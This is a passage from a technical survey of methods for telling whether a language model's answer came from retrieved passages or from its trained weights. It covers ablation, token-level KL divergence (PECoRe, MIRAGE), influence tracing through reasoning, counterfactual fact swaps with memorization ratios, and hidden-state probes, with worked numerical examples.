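Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removals to train a model to cite better. They score a citation for a statement r by how far the statement's probability falls without the cited sentences E, and by how well it holds up with only those sentences in the context. Added together, the two parts simplify to

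log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The model generates ten candidate citations, and the method chooses the one with the highest score. On a set of long-document tasks, this raised citation F1, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the better citations and then again choosing among ten candidates raised F1 to 79.1. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256, but it was applied to a model not specially trained to cite.

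These F1 scores come from GPT-4o checking whether the cited text supports each statement, so they do not show that the model used that text. If the model can already produce the statement from its weights, both terms of the formula will be high whatever it cites, and the formula's score will barely distinguish a good citation from a bad one.

### What removal does to the rest of the input

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. If the model then stops saying that Charlie visits San Francisco, the removed sentence will get a high score, even though the visits are mentioned only in the sentence about "he".

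AT2 and *Tokengeist* leave the text in place and block the model's attention to it. The remaining words keep their original positions, so a shift in position can't affect the comparison. Blocking attention doesn't solve the pronoun problem, because the model still can't attend to the sentence about Charlie. Removing whole paragraphs or documents causes fewer of these problems but makes the attribution less precise.

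The largest distortion may come from the instructions in the prompt. Many systems instruct the model to say when the context does not contain the answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used such an instruction when they tested whether a model could verify its own answers. If the prompt for answer B included it, a model that follows instructions would refuse to answer without the passage, and the probability of "Canberra" might fall from 0.98 to almost zero. The capital of Australia would still be stored in the model's weights, and the answer might have come from there even with the passage present. An experimenter can avoid the refusal by deleting the instruction, but should delete it from both runs. Otherwise, the difference between them would reflect the missing instruction as well as the missing passage.

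## What do token probabilities with and without the documents reveal?

Ablation methods usually score a whole answer or statement. An experimenter can find out which words depended on the passages by making the same comparison at every token.

### Comparing two runs token by token

The model first answers with the passages in its input. The experimenter then removes the passages, feeds the same answer back one token at a time, and records the probabilities the model computes for each next token. Researchers call this forced decoding. If the model instead wrote a new answer without the passages, it might use different wording, and then the two answers couldn't be compared token by token.

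Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, tested several measures of the difference between the two runs. The log-ratio is the change in log-probability that ablation methods use, computed for the single token the model wrote:

log-ratio = ln [p(y with passages) / p(y without passages)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence covers every token in the model's vocabulary:

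KL = Σ p(v with passages) × ln [p(v with passages) / p(v without passages)].

Here y is the token the model wrote, and v is any token it could have written. Both measures use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio the experimenter would get if the model drew its next token many times with the passages present.

If each of the four invented answers is a single token, the log-ratios equal the earlier changes in log-probability. The KL divergence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens, so the table gives the smallest value consistent with the figures.

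| | Log-ratio | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.95 with the passage, 0.02 without) | 3.86 | 3.52 |
| B (0.98 and 0.90) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| C (0.93 and 0.90) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| D (0.96 and 0.05) | 2.95 | 2.71 |

The KL divergence groups the answers the same way as the log-ratio. If "Canberra" is two tokens, nearly all of D's 2.95 nats come from the first, because the passage barely changes the probability of the second token once the first is given.

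The log-ratio and the KL divergence can give different results. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 with or without a passage, but the passage raises "Melbourne" from 0.05 to 0.45 and lowers "Sydney" from 0.45 to 0.05. If the model writes "Canberra", the log-ratio is 0 but the KL divergence is 0.88.

The KL divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether the passage made the chosen token more or less likely. Suppose a passage names Sydney as Australia's capital and lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.90 to 0.30, but the model writes "Canberra" anyway. The KL divergence is at least 1.03, which could make the answer look grounded in the passage. The log-ratio for "Canberra" is −1.10, which shows that the passage made the answer less likely.

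### From sensitive tokens to citations

Sarti and colleagues use these measures in PECoRe, a method that links words in a model's output to the context words that influenced them. It computes a measure such as the KL divergence at every output token and flags tokens that score well above the text's average. In the main tests, the threshold was one standard deviation above that average.

For each flagged token, PECoRe finds what the model would have written at that point without the context. In one English-to-French translation, the model continued "Sont-" with "elles", the feminine "they". Without the context, it would have produced the masculine "ils". PECoRe then uses gradients to estimate how strongly each context token affects the contrast between the two runs. The tokens with the largest gradients are the likely cues. This takes far fewer runs than ContextCite's regression, but a gradient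 estimates the effect of a tiny change to a token, which can differ from the effect of removing it.

The researchers tested PECoRe on 650 translations in which annotators had marked the ambiguous words and the context that settled their meaning. The KL divergence identified the ambiguous words at least as well as the log-ratio did. On one set of ambiguous pronouns, though, the best model chose correctly in 83% of cases but needed the context to do so in only 58% of all cases. In the other 25%, the model's own tendencies happened to give the right word, for example because it used the masculine by default.

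*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapts PECoRe to produce citations. Its method, MIRAGE, flags answer tokens by KL divergence and uses gradients to score every token in the retrieved documents. For each flagged token, it keeps either the three highest-scoring document tokens or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. Each answer sentence gets all the citations of its flagged tokens.

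The researchers first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in five languages. On 1,144 examples where the model reproduced the annotated answer, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time with the top 5% of tokens. Agreement rose to 86.7% when they tuned the KL threshold on 142 annotated examples. A support checker with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% with machine translation into English and 68.0% without it.

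The annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so these figures do not measure how well MIRAGE detects what the model used. If the model had recalled "Canberra" in answer B, a method that correctly left the passage uncited would lose a point. Support checkers therefore have an advantage on this test. One of them, a tuned version of Google's PaLM 2, agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on the full dataset, compared with 86.9% for MIRAGE.

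The second test used ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions from Reddit. Two models with 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat, wrote answers with citations. The researchers then replaced these citations with ones from MIRAGE, and a support checker scored both sets of citations.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's own citations | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| MIRAGE on Zephyr's answers | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
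| Llama 2's own citations | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| MIRAGE on Llama 2's answers | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

The models left more than half of their sentences uncited, which explains much of their low recall. Both date from 2023, and a newer model trained to cite might leave fewer sentences uncited.

One disagreement suggests that MIRAGE measures something other than support. Zephyr wrote that a code could prevent a security alarm, while a retrieved document explained how to cancel an accidental alarm. Zephyr and the support checker both cited that document for the sentence, but MIRAGE cited none. When the answer read "cancel" instead of "prevent", MIRAGE cited the document. The original sentence may not have depended on the document, or its token probabilities may have shifted too little to stand out from the rest of the answer.

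The second possibility arises because MIRAGE's untuned threshold depends on the other tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and "Canberra" has a KL divergence of 0.05, as in B, while the other nine have 0.005 each. The threshold is then about 0.02, and MIRAGE flags "Canberra". If one of the other tokens instead had A's 3.52, the threshold would rise to about 1.4 and MIRAGE would no longer flag "Canberra", even though its divergence was still 0.05. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the experimenter has to decide where to set it.

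The same contrast can change what a model writes. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes context-aware decoding, which amplifies the difference between the probabilities with and without the context before the model chooses each token. This method makes a model follow its documents more closely, especially when they contradict what it learned in training, but it does not show where an answer produced by ordinary decoding came from.

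### How easily a context moves the answer

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use the KL divergence to study groups of questions. They expected a model to rely on memory when given the context "Harry hugged Voldemort" and asked how friendly the two characters are. If the names were Susie and Alia, who are unfamiliar to the model, they expected it to rely on the context.

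"Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models" defines a context's persuasion score as the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with the context and without it. An entity's susceptibility score, for a given question, is the average persuasion score over many contexts.

Suppose two equally likely contexts each name a different capital for an invented country, and the model gives the named city a probability of 0.9 and the other city 0.1. The baseline, averaged over the contexts, is 0.5 for each city. Each context has a persuasion score of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, so the susceptibility is also 0.37. For a well-known country, the model might give the true capital 0.95 with one context and 0.85 with the other. The susceptibility would then be about 0.01.

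The baseline is an average over contexts, so it can differ from the closed-book answer. If every context named the same false capital and the model always adopted it, the susceptibility would be zero. Du and colleagues reduced this risk by using 600 varied contexts for each of 122 kinds of relation.

The tests used six Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and published training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open-ended, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility tended to fall as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

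The persuasion score is also an imperfect guide to whether a model followed a context. For 59% of the open questions and 34% of the yes-or-no questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores than the others. To save computation, the researchers used only the first token of each answer, so a passage that changed the answer from "San Diego" to "San Francisco" might appear to have no effect. A later paper, *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025), presents a targeted persuasion score, which estimates how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target and so avoids counting shifts in other directions as persuasion.

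### When only the wording changes

A passage can change an answer's wording without supplying its facts. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, the model translated a sentence about multiple sclerosis into French. It wrote "la maladie" ("the disease") when the input included the preceding sentence, and the French abbreviation for multiple sclerosis when it didn't. PECoRe correctly flagged the difference, although both translations referred to the same disease. In another example, the model turned a rugby score of 26-00 into "26:00", apparently because the preceding sentence gave a time as "10:00".

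Changes like these can look as large as those caused by a real dependence on the documents. Suppose a model remembers the date of an event and would normally write it as "August 13, 1896", but the passage gives it as "13 August 1896".

| First token of the answer | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| "13" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "August" | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Either | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If the model writes "13 August 1896", the log-ratio of the first token is 2.89, almost as high as D's. But if either opening reliably leads to the correct date, the probability of giving that date rises only from 0.90 to 0.98, as in B. The experimenter can avoid this error by adding up the probabilities of all wordings that express the same fact, which is easy for dates but difficult for full sentences.

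Function words such as "the" and "which" cause similar trouble, because a passage can change how the model builds a sentence. Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) observe in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* that answers to questions about a document often consist of copied text joined by "glue text". Scoring only names, dates and other content words would remove much of this noise but not all, since names can also match for reasons that have little to do with the claim. Qi and colleagues found that when a model wrote the name of the website Science ABC, MIRAGE credited two documents because both had the name in their titles.

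Even an irrelevant passage can affect the length of a model's response. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that when the prompt included other material, the amount of reasoning models wrote out before answering the same mathematics problems changed significantly. It also found that after a long irrelevant opening, Qwen3-32B's reasoning contained only brief remarks dismissing that opening. An irrelevant passage of similar length and layout is therefore a better baseline than no passage.

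### When the model copies its own answer

Like ContextCite, forced decoding can miss a passage's effect on a statement that follows from earlier text in the response. Suppose the model writes answer A in its first sentence, with a log-ratio of 3.86, and repeats it in its third. The model can copy the second mention from the first, so removing the passage might lower the second mention's probability only from 0.97 to 0.94. Its log-ratio is then 0.03, the same as for answer C, which came from memory.

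Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a correction called CAGE. It starts with any method that scores how much each earlier piece of text influenced a new one, including text the model has already written. For each new piece, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then follows the influence back to the prompt. If A is the matrix of direct shares, the total influence is

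Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A adds paths with one more step.

Suppose 90% of the influence on a sentence of reasoning comes from the passage and 10% from the question. The final answer then gets 80% of its influence from that sentence, 5% directly from the passage and 15% directly from the question. The passage's total share is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77. Counting only direct influence would make the passage look a third as important as the question.

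Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. This measure assumes that the relevant sentences all matter about equally. When the base method used KL divergence, CAGE raised the share from 0.37–0.44 to 0.45–0.50, depending on the model. CAGE also predicted more accurately which sentences would lower the response's probability when removed.

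CAGE does not help detect memory, however, because the shares it assigns to parts of the prompt always add up to 1. For answer C, it would split all the credit between the question and the useless passage, leaving none for the weights.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Copying matters most for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the final answer often condenses that reasoning. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat "thought attribution" as a separate task that traces the final response to the model's reasoning as well as to the user's question.

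The reasoning may contain facts from the weights, since Calderon and colleagues found that models can recall some facts only by reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two explanations for why reasoning helps even on simple factual questions. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. Training can strengthen this ability, as *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows with questions the models had to answer without documents.

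Once a recalled fact is in the reasoning, the model can copy it just as it would copy a fact from a passage. Suppose the model writes answers A and C in its reasoning and then repeats them as final answers, with the following invented log-ratios.

| | First mention, in the reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (from the passage) | 3.86 | 0.01 |
| C (from memory) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The final answers look the same, so an experimenter has to score the first mention of the answer in the model's reasoning. People outside the company that runs the model can't do this if the company hides the reasoning.

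Even the first mention can be misleading. A passage might prompt the model to write down related facts, which then help it recall the answer. Those facts stay in the text when the experimenter removes the passage, so the answer's probability may barely fall even though the passage indirectly led to the answer. Summing the log-ratios of all the reasoning tokens would capture this indirect effect but would also include every change of style. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to score single words in the prompt. The paper also found that models often judged that removing an influential word would make no difference, so asking the model is a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

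Like CAGE, newer methods trace influence through the reasoning. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which follows influence from the output through the reasoning to the input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, argues that FlashTrace covers only a limited number of steps, so it gives too little credit to evidence that passes through many steps and too much to the reasoning text. The paper's own method adds up influence over every path.

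These methods trace how tokens influence each other, which may not match what the tokens mean to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, but that the text they form is not a faithful explanation of that computation. Even if the reasoning includes "according to the document", the fact that follows may have come from the weights.

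The experimenter can also let the model reason from the beginning without the passages, instead of holding the original reasoning fixed. If the model then answers A's question correctly in 2% of runs, compared with 95% with the passage, the passage's effect is visible in the final answer again. This requires many runs because the reasoning varies between them. It also gives the model a new chance to recall the fact, so the answer may stay the same even if the model originally copied it from the passage.

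## Does the answer follow when a fact in the passage is changed?

In a counterfactual swap, the experimenter keeps the passage but replaces the relevant fact with a different one, then checks whether the answer changes to match. This is useful when the model could have produced the original answer without the passage, because removing the passage reveals little in that case.

### How a swap works

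The experimenter first asks the question without the passage, to confirm that the model has an answer in memory. They then replace every mention of the answer in the passage with something of the same type, such as a different city if the answer is a city. Finally, they ask the question again with the edited passage and sort the outputs into three groups: the substitute, the original answer, and anything else.

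Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the editing. In one of their examples, a passage about the First World War says that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Asked whom the US fought, the model still answers "Germany". They summarize such results with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitutes).

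Suppose a model answers 100 questions after a fact in each passage is swapped. It gives the substitute answer 70 times, the original answer 20 times and some other answer 10 times. The ratio of original answers to original and substitute answers combined is 20 / (20 + 70), or 0.22.

The ratio leaves out the other answers, so it can hide a large difference between models. A model that gave 28 substitutes, 8 original answers and 64 other answers would also have a ratio of 0.22, although it followed the passage far less often.

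Du and colleagues point out that the ratio is also low when the model never knew the original answer. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the unedited passage, but the model could have read those answers in the passage without knowing them. If the model above knew only 50 of the 100 facts, all 20 original answers would probably come from those 50. If the other 30 answers about those facts were 25 substitutes and 5 other answers, the ratio for known facts would be 20/(20 + 25), or 0.44.

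### The four invented answers after a swap

The outcomes below are invented, like the answers themselves.

| | Edit to the passage | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | The obscure fact becomes another of the same type | The new fact |
| B | "Canberra" becomes "Sydney" | "Sydney" |
| C | Nothing relevant to edit | – |
| D | "Australia" becomes "New Zealand" | "Wellington" |

For A, swapping the fact leads to the same conclusion as removing the passage. The two tests lead to different conclusions for B, because removing the passage hardly changed the probability of "Canberra".

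The swap is most useful for D. The word "Wellington" is not in the edited passage, so the model must have supplied it from its weights. It would not have answered "Wellington" if the passage had still mentioned Australia. The answer therefore needed both the passage and the weights, which removing the passage could not show.

### Early results

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a Google model they trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. When they changed the answer in the passage, the version trained on Natural Questions usually gave the new answer no more than half the time, and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A version trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

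Much of the measured memory came from the question-answering training data. The ratio was 29.5% on questions T5 had seen in that data but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. On the questions T5 had seen, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that training with several passages per question also produced low ratios, below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

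In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. An ordinary 11-billion-parameter version gave the passage's answer 79% of the time with original passages and 67% with edited ones. After training that included edited and irrelevant passages, that 67% rose to 85%.

The supposed memory answers were less successful. They matched the true answer 31% of the time with no passage, 45% with an edited passage and 75% with the original. An answer that came only from the weights would not have changed with the passage. This is partly because the model was trained with identical targets for the two answers whenever the passage was unedited. But edited passages also influenced the memory answers. When one named the neurologist Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave his name as both answers.

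### Convincing passages and mixed evidence

Some early models may have kept their original answers because the edited passages made little sense. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT still gave Washington, D.C., as the capital after reading that "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". The rest of that sentence points to Washington, D.C., so ChatGPT could have reached that answer without ignoring the passage.

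Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting the false answers instead. They first asked each model for its own answer and supporting background, and kept a question only if the model gave the same answer again after reading that background. When given two passages supporting the false answer and none supporting the original, eight models had memorization ratios between 2% and 16% on PopQA.

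When one passage supported each answer, the memorization ratio rose to between 43% and 65%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but once any passage contains the original answer, we can't tell from the ratio whether the model recalled that answer or read it. The order of the passages also mattered a great deal for some models. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came second. Its memory was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how it handled the passages.

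*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) edited passages for 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer when the model answered correctly without the passage but the passage was wrong. The last column gives the memorization ratio calculated from these percentages.

| | Original answer | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
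|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 0.27 |

Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 have almost the same ratio, but Llama 3 was about twice as likely to give neither answer. These rates depend on the researchers' choice of edits, many of which were deliberately extreme. The models followed the passage less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. GPT-4 adopted the passage's claim less often when prompted to use its own judgment than when prompted to adhere strictly to the passage.

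### Results on newer models

Recent models usually, but not always, follow a single contradicting statement, as in the test by Jeripity Venkata described earlier. That paper attributes the disagreement between Longpre and Xie to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted the model's memory.

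Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found much larger differences between models and between kinds of fact. They tested models that accept both text and images, using only facts each model had already recalled correctly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model repeated its original answer after a statement contradicted it, when the question named the person or building in text.

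| | Country of a building | Celebrity's occupation | Celebrity's birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89 | 49 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 91 | 60 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22 | 26 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 81 | 43 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35 | 14 | 3 |

Ministral 3 14B kept its answer 91% of the time when a building's country was changed but 7% of the time when a birth year was changed, so no single rate describes how strongly a model relies on memory. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its answers more often than both the smaller and the larger Qwen models. One possible reason for the high country figures is that a building's name, which was still in the question, often hints at where it is, while the question has no such clue to a birth year.

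It also helps to compare facts the model knew with facts it did not. *TASK Memory* (2026) did this with updated facts, apparently supplied as text. When Llama-3.1-8B had the old fact in its weights, it returned to that fact 46.3% of the time and adopted the new one 16.4 percentage points less often than when it had not known the old fact. Qwen3-8B returned to the old fact 9.3% of the time and showed no detectable difference between known and unknown facts. Stored knowledge evidently interfered with the use of the text, at least for Llama.

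### When every name is invented

An experimenter can keep a model from answering from memory by replacing every detail in the passage that it might have learned in training. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction to each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program. They made ten fictitious versions of every document and its questions, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Each version kept the structure of the original, so it required the same reasoning. They note that an earlier benchmark, CofCa, used different questions for its real and fictitious documents, which could by itself have explained the difference in scores.

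All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. It also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions whose answers the models only had to find in the text, and this drop was statistically significant for six models. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

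When the models got reasoning questions wrong, between 1.0% and 3.2% of their answers matched those from the real articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 325 of these questions wrong, and about 2% of those wrong answers matched. If the models had been recalling answers instead of working them out, their mistakes should often have matched.

These results show that a failed swap doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled its answer. The model may have misread the edited passage, made a reasoning mistake, or had trouble keeping track of unfamiliar names. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the cause. Three of the nine models did significantly worse even on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacements, where recalling the old answer would have been correct.

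Longpre and colleagues had seen something similar when they examined 40 of T5's answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. Nearly half contained something that was not in the passage. For instance, when a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth were the original or the substitute in different words, which the exact-match test had missed.

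MemoReason's questions also contained the invented names, so they had little in them to prompt recall of the original facts. A model is unlikely to produce a fact about Apollo when the question names a space program that never existed. MemoReason's low figures therefore do not show that recall is rare in ordinary swaps. In the study by Paraselli and colleagues, the questions named real buildings and people, and some models often gave the answers they had learned in training.

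The drop in accuracy also doesn't show how many answers came from memory when the documents were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.4 points on the fictitious articles, but that could have happened even if all its correct answers about the real articles came from memory, as long as it could answer nearly as well from the text when it had to.

### What a successful swap leaves open

When B's passage names Sydney, the model answers "Sydney", but it may still have answered "Canberra" from its weights when it had the original passage. The swap creates a conflict between the passage and the weights that was not there before, and the model may behave differently because of it.

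One model might always copy the answer from the passage, while another might recall an answer first and change it only if the passage contradicts it. Both would answer "Canberra" with the original passage and "Sydney" with the edited one, so the swap could not distinguish them, even though the second model's "Canberra" came from memory.

The test can also wrongly suggest that the original answer came from the weights. A model that still answers "Canberra" after the swap may have processed the altered passage but answered from its weights because the two conflicted. When the passage agreed with its weights, the same model might well have copied "Canberra" from the passage.

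Some T5 results suggest that a conflict between the passage and memory changes how a model processes the passage. When T5 followed the edit on questions from its training data, it was less confident in the substitute than it had been in the original answer 70% of the time. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the figure was only 52%, which is about chance. The edited sentences may have sounded odd in both groups, so the extra uncertainty on familiar questions probably came from memory.

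Longpre and colleagues also replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", which creates no conflict with the model's memory. T5 gave the original name more often in this test than it gave the original answer when the swap changed the facts. It may have relied on memory more when the passage agreed with it, in which case the fact-changing swaps understated its use of memory. Or it may have taken "Simon Peter" from the passage and converted it to the more familiar name. The test is a useful control in either case, because at least 15% of the answers matched neither name, which shows that an edit can disturb the output even when it doesn't change the facts.

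### Implausible edits

Models follow an edit less often when the new value is hard to believe. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used to treat agitation. Without a passage, it answered 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when a passage gave that false figure, but when the passage gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

The second answer matches what GPT-4o produced from memory, but the model could only treat 45 and 300 differently if it had processed both numbers. When a model keeps its original answer, the passage did not determine that answer, but the model may still have read it.

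An absurd edit can lead the model to an answer it did not give before. GPT-4o answered "Kharkiv" when asked, without a passage, where a man named Ivan Rybovalov was born. The researchers then gave it a passage in which they had changed the original birthplace, Simferopol, to "Simpsonsopolis", and it answered "Simferopol". The invented name or another clue in the passage may have helped it recall or guess the real one. An experimenter who saw only that the answer had not followed the edit might attribute the answer to recall and miss the passage's contribution.

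A replacement of the wrong type causes a similar problem. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name or place, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. A realistic replacement is a better test of whether the model uses the passage, although the result can still depend on other features, such as how authoritative the source is said to be.

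### Incomplete edits

A swap is incomplete if the input still contains evidence for the original answer, as with the Washington Monument. Automated editing often leaves such evidence behind or makes the text hard to follow. When Longpre and colleagues tested people on the same task, participants chose the substitute 82% of the time in edited passages and the expected answer 91% of the time in unedited ones. Flawed edits may therefore explain some of the cases where T5 didn't give the substitute.

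The problem is worse in a system that retrieves several documents, because the experimenter has to edit all of them. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the edited one, GPT-4o gave the original answer 54% of the time, up from 36%, and the substitute 38% of the time, down from 58%. The added documents may have contained the original fact, or the longer input may have made the edited document less prominent. An experimenter who doesn't check the documents could conclude that an answer came from the model's weights when the model had read it in one of them.

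MemoReason illustrates how much work a consistent edit takes. If a document reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and lifespans must be realistic. An AI system drafted the annotations and people checked them, which took about 200 hours for the 100 documents. The checkers corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

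Tighidet and colleagues also tested documents with only some of the names and numbers replaced. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. They attribute the dip to conflict between the edited statements and the real entities still in the text.

### Invented values and recent facts

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. The experimenter makes two copies of a passage, gives one fact a different invented value in each, and asks the same question about both. The paper uses this design to test a method that stores passages in small sets of additional weights, but the design also works for passages in the input. In B, one copy might give the capital as "Tarvel" and the other as "Monsk". The two values are equally unfamiliar, so a difference between the answers must come from the passage. The question still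 names Australia, though, so the conflict with the model's memory remains.

Inventing the country as well would remove the conflict. A model that reads that Tarvel is the capital of Velland, and answers "Tarvel", must have taken the name from the passage. That answer is good evidence that the model can use such a passage, but not that it did so when the passage was about Australia. The paper recommends first checking that the model does no better than chance without the passage, since even an invented name can hint at an answer.

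Passages containing facts from after the model's training need no editing, so the text is natural and contradicts nothing the model has learned. Wu and colleagues asked six models questions with numerical answers from Associated Press articles published in March 2024. The models answered between 6% and 11% of them correctly without the articles and between 91% and 97% with them, so most of the correct answers must have depended on the articles. Later models may have been trained on those articles, so an experimenter has to collect new ones for each generation of models.

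## Can a classifier read the source from the model's hidden states?

A probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden states a model computed while answering and estimates whether the answer came from the retrieved passage or from the model's weights. Because it uses the original run, it avoids a weakness of counterfactual swaps, which show how the model responds to a different passage but may not show how it arrived at its original answer.

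### How a probe learns

To train a probe, the experimenter runs the language model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at a chosen token each time, and labels each example with its source. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from the list w, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ turns the total into the probability that the answer came from memory. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

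Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and training had produced w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. The state (2, 1) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so the probe labels the answer as memory. The state (0, 1) gives a total of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18, so the probe labels that answer as context.

The probe will use any difference between the two groups of examples, even one that has nothing to do with the source. If all the memory examples were about countries and all the context examples were about villages, a probe could score perfectly by telling countries from villages. Testing it on new examples with the same split would not reveal the mistake.

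The labels are therefore the most important part of the design, but they are hard to get because nobody can look up where an answer came from. So the experimenter has to construct prompts for which the source seems certain.

### Labels from conflicting statements

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, labelled examples by giving a model statements that contradicted its own answers. They first had the model complete a sentence about a fact, such as Elvis Presley's citizenship, and treated the answer as the model's memory even if it was false. They then put a contradicting statement in front of the same sentence, for example that Presley was a citizen of Japan. They labelled the example as context if the model repeated the statement's claim, and as memory if it gave its earlier answer.

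They discarded all other answers, including some with a fairly obvious source. For example, Llama 3 8B first gave "Oregon" as the capital of Harney County. When the prompt placed the capital in Taiwan, the model answered "Burns", the actual county seat. "Burns" was not in the prompt, so it almost certainly came from the weights, but they discarded it because it didn't match the model's first answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses the same labelling rules.

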